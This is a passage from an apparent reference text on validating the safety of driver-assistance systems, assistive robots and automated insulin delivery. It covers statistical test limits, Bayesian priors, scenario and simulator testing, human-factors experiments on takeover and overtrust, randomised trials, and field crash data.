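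The first ten weeks were in spring and early summer, so they included no driving on winter roads, and the drivers were new to the system. The software has also changed since then. TechCentral.ie reports that drivers could previously let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, and that Tesla has now capped this at 10 per cent. RDW has approved changes to the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. The lower cap probably makes the car safer, but the 3/*n* calculation cannot include that judgement.

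### A trial with a hundred patients

The same arithmetic applies to medical trials, which are much smaller. If 100 people use a new insulin pump and none has a serious adverse event, the upper limit on the risk is about 3 per cent. If 100,000 people later used the pump, up to 3,000 of them could be seriously harmed without exceeding that limit. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 patients without a serious adverse event.

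The length of the trial matters too. A hundred people using the pump for three months provide 25 patient-years, and the upper limit is then 0.12 events per patient-year. Someone who wears a pump for decades needs a far lower rate. A three-month trial also cannot reveal a fault that takes a year to appear, such as a battery that ages badly.

With very few patients, the simple rule is inaccurate, so testers should use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Seven people have used GlucOS, the insulin system with the small verified dosing function. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the formula gives an upper limit of 35 per cent on the risk of such harm. A trial this small can show that a device works in practice and uncover common problems, but the argument for the device's safety has to rest on other evidence.

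### How a proof can shorten testing

The 3/*n* limit does not account for what engineers knew before the test, which may include a proof about the controller, years of experience with an earlier model and millions of simulated runs. Bayesian inference lets them express this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the test results. In practice, nobody can justify a complete prior, and an optimistic one can make a dangerous system look safe.

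Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior, which consists of one or two claims about the failure rate that engineers are prepared to defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method considers every prior consistent with those claims and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Take a requirement of no more than 5 deaths per billion kilometres. Suppose that a proof and other evidence make the engineers 90 per cent confident that the true rate is at most 0.5. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 0.5, and the other 10 per cent just above 5, where the car fails the requirement but is hardest to catch. After *n* billion kilometres without a death, the confidence that the car meets the requirement is

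0.9·exp(−0.5*n*) / [0.9·exp(−0.5*n*) + 0.1·exp(−5*n*)].

This reaches 95 per cent at *n* = 0.166, or 166 million kilometres, compared with 600 million under the 3/*n* rule. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.5 per billion km | Distance without a death to reach 95% confidence in a rate of at most 5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 654 million km |
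| 80% | 346 million km |
| 90% | 166 million km |
| 94% | 43 million km |
| 95% or more | None |

Comparing the distances is useful but inexact, because 95 per cent means something different in each method. In the 3/*n* rule, 95 per cent is how often the method would correctly reject a system whose rate was above the limit. In the Bayesian calculation, it is a degree of belief that this particular car meets the requirement.

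When the starting confidence comes from a proof, engineers have to judge how likely its assumptions are to hold. Suppose there are three: the code matches the model, the detector's errors stay within their bound, and drivers respond in time. If the engineers are 97 per cent sure of each, and the three are independent, they are 91 per cent sure of all of them and need about 133 million kilometres of testing. If they are only 90 per cent sure of each, their confidence in all three falls to 73 per cent and the distance rises to about 434 million kilometres. Few people could say whether they are 97 or 90 per cent sure that drivers will respond in time, yet using the lower figure for all three assumptions adds about 300 million kilometres.

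The gain is therefore lost if the prior is poorly supported. If the evidence supports a starting confidence of only 50 per cent but the engineers claim 90, they will stop after 166 million kilometres believing that they have reached 95 per cent, when starting from 50 per cent would give only 68. If they claim 95 per cent at the start, they need no driving at all, and their conclusion is just their initial judgement.

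A single death also reduces the engineers' worst-case confidence to zero. They were 90 per cent confident that the death rate was at most 0.5 per billion. That range includes zero, so the least favourable prior can now put all 90 per cent there, and the death rules out a rate of zero. To avoid this loss of confidence, they also have to defend a lower limit above zero, in effect admitting in advance that the car will sometimes kill someone.

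Researchers disagree about how much a Bayesian approach can achieve, but their views are compatible, because any reduction in road testing comes from earlier evidence of safety and not from the statistical method. Zhao and colleagues see substantial advantages where a design gives strong reasons to expect safety before any road testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise suggests that high initial confidence could make the necessary testing feasible. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving on real roads.

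Evidence from one place can also support a claim about another, but it counts for less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example that starts from a prior confidence of 0.8. In it, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one set of operating conditions replace only about 120 in a new set, even though the new conditions contain fewer adverse situations.

### Scenario tests and the search for rare dangers

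Most of the 600 million kilometres would be uneventful. Scenario testing instead creates situations in which a crash is more likely, such as a car cutting in or a child stepping out from behind a van. On a test track, engineers replace the child with a dummy on a moving platform and repeat the run at different speeds and distances. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of the Tesla system on tracks and public roads, over more than 3,000 hours.

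A test run can show directly that a car fails to brake for a dummy, but it is harder to say what a pass means for ordinary traffic. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, where each test is an encounter with a feature such as a crossing or a traffic light. If the encounters were independent, the upper limit on the event rate would be about one in 77,000 encounters. If 40,000 Dutch drivers each met 50 such features a day, that limit would allow up to 26 safety-critical events a day across the fleet. The encounters are not really independent, however, because the cars repeat the same routes.

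The meaning of a pass also depends on how failure is defined. Tesla's car passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 75, in ways that the company did not class as safety-critical.

Track tests are too slow to cover every variation of even one traffic situation. Suppose five features matter when another car cuts in, such as the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, the sharpness of the manoeuvre and the grip of the road. Trying 20 values of each would require 3.2 million runs. At ten minutes per run, that would take about 60 years of continuous testing on a track. A thousand computers, each simulating one run per second, would finish in under an hour. But real traffic has far more than five features, so even a simulator cannot try every combination.

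Engineers therefore let software search for the dangerous cases. The software gives every run a score, such as the distance left when the car stops, and changes the conditions to make the score worse. The emergency braking system from the beginning of this reference can serve as an example, with a car travelling at 20 metres per second and an obstacle detected at 45 metres. These three runs show the search at work:

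1. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 35 metres and has 10 to spare.
2. The search tries a more slippery road, with a deceleration of 6. The car needs 43.3 metres and has 1.7 to spare.
3. The search continues in the same direction. At a deceleration of 5, the car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle.

A random sample of mostly dry roads could easily have missed this. The search for faults in the artificial pancreas worked the same way, but used glucose instead of distance. When applied to cars, this kind of search can also produce crashes that no car could avoid, for example by steering a lorry into the car's side. Engineers can filter these out with rules such as RSS, which define what a car should have been able to prevent.

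Importance sampling can help engineers estimate how often a crash found in simulation would happen in real traffic. If one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, ordinary simulation would take 96 million runs to produce the 96 crashes needed for an estimate within 20 per cent. Engineers could instead make short gaps and slippery roads so common in the simulator that 1 run in 100 ends in a crash. If the conditions in each of those crashes are 10,000 times rarer in real traffic than in the simulator, each counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash, and about 9,600 runs are enough.

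To set the weights, engineers must know how common each condition is in real traffic. If they underestimate how often black ice occurs by a factor of ten, they underestimate the crashes it causes by the same factor. Their estimate also leaves out crashes caused by anything that nobody has put in the simulator, such as a mattress falling from a roof rack.

### Whether to believe the simulator

Running more simulations reduces the random error in the result but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. A billion kilometres simulated with every pedestrian clearly visible would give a very precise result, but it wouldn't show how the vehicle responds to pedestrians who are hard to see.

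Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that engineers state and justify the role of each simulation, and establish confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the software that runs it. They also want tests to be as repeatable as possible. If engineers have to alter the driving system to make it work in the simulator, for example by replacing the camera's output with a list of objects, they should explain why the results still apply to the unaltered system.

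A simulator for driver assistance has several parts, and each needs its own check:

| Part of the simulator | Possible check | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the car | Compare simulated stopping distances with track measurements | Worn tyres or ice outside the measured range |
| Cameras and radar | Compare the detector's errors on real and simulated images of the same scenes | Dirt, glare or unusual clothing that the graphics do not reproduce |
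| Other road users | Compare gaps and reactions with recorded traffic | People who behave differently near an assisted car |
| The car's own driver | Compare glances and response times with experiments | Habits that develop over months of use |
| The simulation software | Repeat identical runs and compare the results | A fault that gives the same wrong answer every time |

A simulator should be compared with real cases that nobody used to adjust it. Otherwise engineers are only checking that they adjusted it well. Agreement on one quantity also doesn't show that the simulator is accurate on others. A simulator that predicts stopping distances to within a metre may still be wrong about whether the camera detects a cyclist.

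Thumm and colleagues tested a contact-limiting robot arm both in simulation and in reality. The robot got nearly the same amount of work done in each, but the collision tests did not match the team's assumption about how much energy a blow transfers. Although the error happened to be on the safe side, the team discovered it only through physical collisions.

### Virtual patients with type 1 diabetes

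Before designers of automated insulin pumps could try a new dosing algorithm on people, they needed evidence that it was reasonably safe, which traditionally meant animal trials. These are slow and expensive, and an animal's glucose does not respond to food and insulin quite as a person's does. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova developed a computer simulator, and in January 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of these algorithms. A group of companies and universities could then go straight from simulation to a small human trial.

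The UVA/Padova simulator combines a model of the body with models of the glucose sensor and the pump. The body model uses the equations of the Dalla Man model, which Chen and colleagues used in their verification. Carbohydrate passes from the stomach through the gut into the blood, the liver adds glucose, and the tissues remove it. Insulin seeps from under the skin into the blood and acts after a delay. The sensor model adds realistic errors to each reading, and the pump model delivers insulin in small separate amounts, as a real pump does.

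A virtual patient is a set of values for these equations, such as body weight, the speed of digestion and the strength of insulin's effect. The version the FDA accepted has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. This variety is important because a dose that suits an average adult may be dangerous for a small child who is very sensitive to insulin. Researchers can also give all 300 virtual patients twice the insulin they need for a meal, which no ethics committee would allow with real children.

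An algorithm that causes severe low glucose in virtual patients is unlikely to reach real ones. One that succeeds in simulation still needs a cautious trial on people, because the simulator replaces only the animal stage of testing. If none of the 300 virtual patients comes to harm, the 3/*n* limit on the proportion harmed is 1 per cent for the population from which the researchers drew those sets of values. That limit applies to real patients only if the equations and the spread of values are right, and simulating each virtual patient for another thousand nights would not show whether they are.

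The original version did not include glucagon, a hormone that raises low glucose, and its virtual patients responded to insulin the same way at breakfast as at dinner. The developers added glucagon in a 2013 version and changes in insulin's effect over the day in a later one. Exercise, illness, stress and alcohol also affect glucose strongly, but their effects are much harder to describe in equations. User mistakes, such as forgetting to announce a meal or misjudging its size, occur in the simulation only if a researcher adds them.

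In 2014, Roberto Visentin and colleagues in Padova and Virginia compared the 2013 version of the simulator with measurements from a clinical trial. Twenty-four people with type 1 diabetes had eaten dinner and breakfast on two occasions, once with an algorithm controlling their insulin and once without, which gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. They found that the simulated glucose curves matched the measured ones well. This supports using the simulator for meals under medical supervision, which is how early trials of a new algorithm usually begin. It provides much less support for predicting overnight glucose in a teenager on a pump who has played football all afternoon and skipped dinner.

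## Experiments and surveys with drivers, robot users and patients

A simulator can reproduce a driver's slow response or a patient's forgotten meal only if somebody has measured how real people behave. To measure this, researchers give volunteers an assisted car, a robot or a new pump and record what happens. A good experiment can isolate the effect of one change, such as a warning sound or a new dosing algorithm, by keeping everything else the same across groups.

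### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

Cars with driver assistance usually check that the driver is looking ahead or holding the wheel. Victor and colleagues tested how much protection this gives in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, described in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable system while following another car. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed an obstacle the driver had to avoid, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag.

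Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limitations did not prevent this. Given the sample size, the true proportion under the same conditions could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise they had to act. Half an hour of smooth driving had led them to expect the car to deal with it.

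Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined how 76 drivers supervising an automated car responded to an obstacle. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change their responses. Drivers who had trusted the car to avoid the obstacle reacted later than the others or not at all, and all the drivers who crashed came from this group. However, the drivers reported their trust only after the event, and those who crashed had a reason to say they had expected the car to brake.

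These experiments show that a camera can confirm that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not that the driver is ready to brake. They do not give a crash rate for real roads, because the researchers put an obstacle in front of every driver, whereas a good system might leave the driver to handle one only once in many thousands of kilometres.

### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time runs from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

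| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the system reaches its limit | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| Closed eyes instead of staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s longer |
| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
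| A warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The results for closed eyes and for types of warning come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers took longer to take over control when they were given more time, so takeover time partly measures when people choose to act. In one study, drivers given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds. In another, drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A designer who allows ten seconds because drivers took ten seconds in an unhurried test may allow more time than they need, while one who relies on the stop-sign result will allow far too little.

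The average was 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems and 2.80 seconds for higher levels. If the speeds and braking rates stay the same as before, using 2.14 seconds in the RSS formula for following distance increases the safe gap at 108 km/h from 127 metres to about 159. The Level 2 figure applies to drivers with their hands off the wheel, because Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required a hand on it.

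Average takeover times are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. In a hypothetical case, takeover times average 2.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal curve, which is often used for response times because it has a long tail of slow ones. One driver in 100 then takes more than 5.7 seconds, and one in 1,000 takes more than 7.6. At 108 km/h, the car travels 75 metres in 2.5 seconds and about 230 metres in 7.6 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had a much wider spread of times.

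Drivers in laboratory experiments look better at taking over from the automated system than ordinary drivers because they get more practice. People who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time, and some experiments require several takeovers in an hour. A driver who last had to take over three months ago lacks this recent practice. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car.

A driver can also take over quickly and still drive badly. When people steer, their gaze guides their hands. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation breaks this link, and in an earlier experiment, drivers who took over from automatic steering were less stable and came closer to a collision than those who had steered throughout.

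In everyday Level 2 driving, the system often issues no takeover request from which to measure a driver's reaction time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures the time between the driver's first action and the system's disengagement. A driver who brakes before any alarm sounds because a lorry ahead looks unsteady has done what a supervisor should do, but most takeover experiments could not score this response.

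### Hands-off driving and attention warnings

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera watches their eyes, and it can change lanes by itself. In *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024) lent Super Cruise cars to 12 drivers around Washington, DC, for ten days each. The cars attempted 698 lane changes, of which the system initiated 510 and the drivers 188. Drivers checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulders for nearly all of them. They made about as many checks, of about the same length, as when they changed lanes themselves, and the checks did not decline over the ten days.

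This is encouraging, but 698 lane changes by 12 people are much stronger evidence about those 12 than about drivers in general. Even if all 12 were attentive, up to 22 per cent of drivers could be the kind who are not, according to the exact formula that also applies to small medical trials. Llaneras and colleagues recommend longer studies.

A lane change is also an unusually easy time to stay alert, because the driver knows it is coming. NatCen's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a broader review of driver assistance for the British government, found that drivers were less attentive to and aware of the traffic with Level 2 systems than in manual driving. The two findings are compatible if drivers pay attention during lane changes but lose focus in the long stretches between them.

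In November 2024, General Motors, two industry associations and others gave a presentation on attention during automated lane changes to the United Nations group drafting the Level 2 rules. UNECE documents from May 2024 also include a Japanese study of unexpected malfunctions during hands-off use. In 2025, the European Commission's research centre presented work on how well driver monitoring works and how drivers react. The malfunction study addresses the more dangerous case, since an attentive glance during a successful lane change does not show what the driver would do if it went wrong.

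ETSC, a European road-safety campaign group, argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that an ordinary driver can see very little difference between a hands-off Level 2 car that changes lanes and a Level 3 car, although the driver remains responsible for the first and not for the second. The test-track crashes support this concern, because some of those drivers waited for the car to act despite explicit instructions about their role.

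In a study published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles, or roughly one every three miles. A driver can stop the alarm by nudging the wheel, even without looking at the traffic. The participants learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated over time. Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, concluded that escalating reminders are very good at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to make drivers pay attention.

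### People who followed a faulty robot

A driver may expect too much of a car because it has performed well for half an hour. Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology found that people can also rely on a machine that has just performed badly. In their 2016 experiment, a wheeled robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but for half of the participants it first went into the wrong room and circled there. While the participant was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then directed the participant towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in.

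All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. If those 13 were typical, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 79 per cent of people in the same situation would follow it. The researchers then had the robot behave worse with a handful of other people. With six of them, it pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two squeezed into the room, two stood by the robot until somebody fetched them, and only two left the way they had come.

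The participants may have followed the robot without trusting its navigation. In a university experiment, they could reasonably assume that nobody would let them get hurt, and some may have taken the robot's directions as instructions from the researchers. A comparison group that followed a person or a plain arrow would help to separate trust in robots from obedience. The result still counts against the assumption that users will correct their own overtrust once they have seen a machine fail. In calibration terms, the participants' trust had very poor resolution, because it hardly changed when the robot's performance did.

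### Assistance and the feeling of control

Users of assistive robot arms often complain that a capable machine leaves them too little to do. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues (2012) compared manual and autonomous control of a robot arm among people with spinal-cord injuries. Autonomous control took less effort, but the people who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied with it.

Most shared control lies between these extremes. The user moves a joystick, software infers what they want to pick up, and the robot arm's movement combines the user's input with the software's help. Shervin Javdani and colleagues compared two methods. The standard one starts to help only once it can predict the user's target with fair confidence. Theirs helps from the beginning by choosing movements that would be useful for several possible targets. If a cup and a plate are both on the left, for example, the arm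 can move left before the software has identified which one the user wants.

In an experiment with ten people, participants completed tasks faster and with less joystick movement when they used the new method. But their opinions of it were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and keeping control. All of them had experience in robotics, so their preferences may differ from those of someone who depends on the arm at every meal.

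Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about different degrees of autonomy in a feeding robot, including the risk that it would make mistakes. The participants did not prefer partial autonomy to low autonomy. Those with milder limitations appeared to expect more of the robot, which makes sense if they have other ways of eating.

These studies measure how people experience a system and whether they keep using it, which proofs about contact force and tests of task completion leave out. A feeding arm that never presses too hard and never drops food can still fail validation if the user feels fed by a machine and stops using it. Designers also cannot rely on averaging users' preferences, because a compromise between someone who wants full control and someone who wants none may suit neither.

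### A randomised trial of automated insulin delivery

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so differences between the groups at the end are unlikely to come from differences at the start, such as one group being younger or more careful. Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) ran one of the main trials of automated insulin delivery, using a system that adjusts background insulin and can give correction doses. They assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to two groups for six months. One group of 112 used the automated system, and the other 56 people used a glucose sensor with a pump that did not automate delivery in this way.

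The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dl. It rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the automated group and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dl also fell by roughly 13 minutes a day relative to the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis after a failure of the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body.

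This is strong evidence that the system improves glucose control on average. A glucose sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, so the automated group alone could have produced nearly 6 million readings. But the trial covered only 56 patient-years of use of the automated system. No severe hypoglycaemia occurred in that time, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about one event per 19 patient-years.

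A trial of this size could easily miss a rare software fault. If the fault causes one overdose per 10,000 patient-years, the chance of seeing even one in 56 patient-years is about 1 in 180. A larger improvement in average glucose would not make the fault less likely, because the average depends mainly on how the dosing algorithm works on ordinary days, and the fault may lie in a battery, a button or an arithmetic error that occurs once a year.

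The average outcome in a trial can improve even while a malfunction injures some patients. An insulin pump that prevents a hundred episodes of severe low blood sugar by dosing well and causes one by failing would have excellent trial results. It might also be the right choice for most patients, but the manufacturer would still need to find and fix the fault. Trials are useful for deciding whether to use the pump, but finding the fault takes proofs, hardware tests and reports from the much larger number of people who use it afterwards.

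### A walking exoskeleton at home

Researchers usually first test exoskeletons in clinics, with a physiotherapist beside the user. Ann Spungen and colleagues (2024) tested one in the homes and neighbourhoods of US veterans with spinal-cord injuries. They assigned 78 people to use a powered exoskeleton as well as their wheelchairs, and 83 to use wheelchairs alone. The home phase lasted four months.

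The researchers had two main outcomes, both based on questionnaires:

| Outcome | Exoskeleton and wheelchair | Wheelchair only |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful improvement in mental health | 12 of 78 (15.4%) | 14 of 83 (16.9%) |
| Meaningful improvement in physical and medical quality of life | 10 of 78 (12.8%) | 11 of 83 (13.3%) |

The exoskeleton made no detectable difference to either. Participants walked only about 2.5 kilometres a month in it, largely because US rules required a trained companion to be present and one was often unavailable. Because the trial tested the exoskeleton under these conditions, it does not show how people would fare if they could walk in it whenever they liked.

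Two of the 78 users had foot fractures related to the exoskeleton. Another nine fractures were unrelated to it and mostly happened while people were moving into or out of their wheelchairs. Paralysis weakens the leg bones, and someone without feeling in a foot may not notice that it is bearing weight badly. With two related fractures among so few users, the true risk could be as high as about 8 per cent. Even that figure is hard to apply elsewhere, because people used the exoskeleton too little to have much exposure to injury.

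A clinic trial could have missed the main problem, because someone is always available there to act as the companion. The safety rule may well have prevented falls, but it also made the device much less useful.

### What people mean when they say they are afraid

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but most respondents have never used the machine in question. In early 2025, the American motoring association AAA reported that 13 per cent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. About six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one.

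The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want to ride in a driverless vehicle if they had the opportunity. The share who said they would not was 56 per cent in 2017 and 63 per cent in 2021. In the 2017 survey, 59 per cent said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member.

AAA asked about fear and Pew asked about desire, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Someone may be unafraid of a driverless taxi but still prefer to drive. Neither question was about Level 2 systems, where the danger is more often that drivers trust the car too much. Most people in a country could be afraid of driverless cars even while many drivers there read messages as a supervised system steers.

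People who use driver assistance judge it by how it performs. FIA Region I (2025), a federation of motoring clubs, found that drivers were particularly dissatisfied with lane keeping on country roads and in bad weather, the conditions in which the federation expects the greatest safety gains. Countries with more trust in these systems also had better-informed users and more advanced roads. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether information builds trust or whether the systems work better on good roads and so deserve more trust.

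Participants in the insulin trial had the automated system switched on about 90 per cent of the time over six months. They were volunteers, but their behaviour is better evidence of acceptance than the opinions of people imagining a robot caregiver.

### Whether people accept systems with proofs

Salehi Fathabadi claims in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that mathematical proofs of robot safety "consistently fail to translate into human trust", and that this keeps sound machines out of use. The claim would matter a good deal for designers if it were true.

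The figures offered to show that proof fails to produce trust come from surveys about AI in general. One found that 44 per cent of people worldwide are comfortable with businesses using AI, and another that 91 per cent of organisations doubt they are ready to use it safely. A person who dislikes automated customer service or fears for their job would count as uncomfortable in the first survey. Neither figure compares systems with proofs to systems without them, so neither can show that the claim is true.

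The most specific example is a hypothetical train control system with a proof that it never causes collisions under stated track conditions. Train operators "may distrust" it and override it because they do not understand its decisions. This is plausible, but a real case points the other way. Passengers on line 14 of the Paris Métro ride trains that run on formally proved control software. Most of them have probably never heard of the proof, so the line shows that people can accept a system with a proof, but not that the proof persuaded them.

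A hospital administrator cannot read the output of a theorem prover, so a proof can hardly reassure them except through the reputation of the specialists who understand it. In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (2026), Salehi Fathabadi warns of "certification theatre", in which a system satisfies formal requirements without addressing people's concerns about understanding, control and responsibility. Salehi Fathabadi proposes involving the people affected in writing the specification, and checking that trust falls after failures and recovers with good performance. The paper illustrates this with formulas for a group of autonomous vehicles and leaves testing for later.

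An experiment could test the original claim fairly directly. Researchers would give everyone the same robot, then tell one randomly chosen group that engineers had proved a stated property, tell a second group about successful tests, and tell a third nothing. The robot would then encounter a situation outside the proof's assumptions, such as a wet floor when the proof assumes a dry one. Ideally, people who knew about the proof would rely on the robot more on the dry floor and less on the wet one. If they relied on it more everywhere, knowing about the proof would have made them more accepting of the robot but less safe.

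In a debate about how to increase acceptance, it is easy to overlook that people may accept a system without proof that it is reliable. Participants followed a lost robot through smoke even though they had no proof that its directions were right.

### What happens after the experiment ends

Most experiments with drivers are short. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* used ten-minute simulator drives by university students and research staff. The drivers' attention changed even in that time, though the researchers caution that such changes might take longer to appear in a real car. Drivers on the test track encountered the obstacle after 30 minutes, and the Super Cruise drivers had their cars for ten days. In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US road-safety agency NHTSA lent Level 2 cars to 120 drivers for four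 weeks each. That is a long time for this kind of research, though still much less than people usually own a car.

Volunteers also know they are being watched. A driver with a camera pointed at their face may avoid using their phone for the first few days, and a patient in a trial has staff to call when the pump does something odd. People who agree to test a robot or a pump are probably more interested in technology than those who refuse. Randomisation removes none of these effects, because they apply to every group in the trial.

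Drivers' habits with assistance systems may take months to form. Dunn and colleagues describe three phases of use. Drivers first find out what the system does, then make it part of their routine, and after long experience may come to rely on it too much. A study that ends during the first phase would observe drivers only when they are most careful.

The AAA Foundation (2019) compared drivers who had borrowed cars for four weeks with drivers who owned theirs. The borrowers were distracted more often with the driver assistance off than with it on. The owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with it on as with it off. A researcher who had studied only the borrowers could have concluded that driver assistance makes people more attentive.

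The comparison does not prove that experience caused the change, because people were not randomly assigned to own or borrow a car. Those who buy a car with driver assistance may be more willing to rely on it from the start. Following the same drivers from their first day with the system through a year or more of ordinary use would distinguish between the two explanations.

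## Records from everyday use and investigations of accidents

Owners keep their cars and insulin pumps for years and use them in conditions that no researcher arranged. Records of that use can reveal injuries and habits that a four-week study would miss. But nobody assigns the machines at random, so a low crash rate may be due to the system, the people who bought it, or the roads where they switch it on.

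### Automatic braking in millions of cars

Automatic emergency braking has the best field evidence of any driver aid. Much of it comes from PARTS, a partnership in which US carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, though Tesla is not a member. For the PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine manufacturers supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles. Analysts matched these with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

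Police reports don't record how far a car had travelled before it crashed, so the analysts needed another measure of exposure. They used crashes in which someone else hit the car from behind. How often that happens depends mainly on how much the car is driven in traffic, and very little on its own automatic brakes. The effectiveness of the brakes is then

1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) / (striking ÷ struck, without it),

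where "striking" counts the cars that ran into the vehicle ahead and "struck" counts those hit from behind. Cars with automatic braking were striking 115,248 times and struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, so the system appears to prevent 58 per cent of these crashes. The analysts then adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the car's model year, which lowered the estimate to 49 per cent.

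The same calculation for the other systems shows how much the adjustment matters:

| System | Crashes it should prevent | Reduction before adjustment | Reduction after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | Hitting pedestrians or cyclists | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) |
| Lane departure warning | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
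| Warning and lane keeping | The same | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | The same | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

Cars with lane centring left the road far less often than cars without any lane system, but the raw difference overstated the benefit of lane centring tenfold. Newer cars are more likely to have lane centring, and they also crash less for many other reasons.

The method can overstate the effect of automatic braking, because if a car stops so abruptly that the driver behind hits it, the number of struck cars rises. But this is unlikely to explain much of an effect as large as 49 per cent. The road results also agree with track tests, since models that failed the US government's braking tests prevented fewer crashes. Automatic braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or heavy truck. Its effectiveness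 rose from 46 per cent in cars from 2015–2017 to 52 per cent in cars from 2021–2023.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same records to study injuries. Automatic braking prevented 55 per cent of rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries, but only 42 per cent of those with serious or fatal ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which automatic braking was not designed to handle. Designers therefore can't assume that halving crashes also halves deaths. Cars with lane centring had 11 per cent fewer road departures with moderate or worse injuries and 12 per cent fewer with serious or fatal ones, but there were so few severe crashes that the second figure could be anything from 1 to 21 per cent.

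### Lane centring and better headlights

The PARTS data showed only whether a system had been installed at the factory, not whether the driver had switched it on. This is a serious limitation for studying Level 2 systems, which drivers have to activate, but a minor one for automatic braking, which most people leave on all the time.

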